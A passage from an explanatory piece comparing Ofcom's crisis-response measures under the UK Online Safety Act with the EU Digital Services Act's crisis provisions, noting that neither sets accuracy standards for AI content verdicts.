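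The measures cover large services with at least a medium risk of certain illegal content, and services of any size with a high risk. This content includes terrorism, hate, threats and foreign interference. A parallel set of measures covers content harmful to children. Each provider should write a protocol that lists the signs it will watch for, who will respond and what they will do. Large providers should also open a direct channel for the police once they decide a crisis is under way. Providers may meet their duties under the Act in other ways, but the law treats those who follow the measures as compliant.

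Ofcom defines a crisis as an extraordinary situation with a serious threat to public safety in the UK that is highly likely to result from, or to cause, a surge in illegal content or content harmful to children. Organisations including Full Fact and the think tank Demos asked it to add disasters and pandemics, or misinformation more generally, to the definition. Ofcom refused, saying that its legal powers cover only those two kinds of content.

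The Southport unrest would probably qualify, since some posts incited hatred or violence. The false video of the collapsed bridge would not, even if it sent ambulances the wrong way, and neither would a false rumour about a safe evacuation route. Police could use their channel to send a platform a denial quickly, but the channel is meant to help the platform find and deal with harmful content. The measures do not require a platform to show the denial to users. They also set no time limit in minutes or hours, only a standard that providers act "as soon as reasonably practicable".

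Murray laid further changes before Parliament on 16 November 2026. They include a recommendation that services keep suspected illegal content out of children's feeds while moderators assess it, which would be a limited way to slow a claim before anyone has reached a verdict. Parliament has 40 days to object, and the changes take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them, so they cannot apply before mid-January 2027.

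The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, defines a crisis more broadly, as extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. The Act's preamble mentions earthquakes, hurricanes, pandemics, wars and terrorism. Under Article 36, the European Commission can require platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess whether they are contributing to the threat, take measures against it and report back. The platform chooses the measures. The requirement lasts up to three months and can be extended once by up to three more.

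Article 36 would do little in the first hours of an emergency, because the Commission can act only after a board of national regulators recommends it. Article 48 is more useful for speed because it provides for voluntary protocols that platforms and authorities draw up in advance. These can include displaying official information prominently and naming a contact person for the crisis. Because the protocols are voluntary, they can help in a flood only if the platforms people use have already signed up.

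Neither Ofcom's crisis measures nor these two articles set a standard for how accurate an AI verdict must be. Ofcom's measures could still produce evidence that researchers lack. Under them, each provider should analyse its response when a crisis ends or after 90 days, whichever comes first. Ofcom also suggests that providers log when and why they made each decision, which could show how long a platform took to notice a rumour and act on it. Providers do not have to publish the analysis, though Ofcom can ask to see it.
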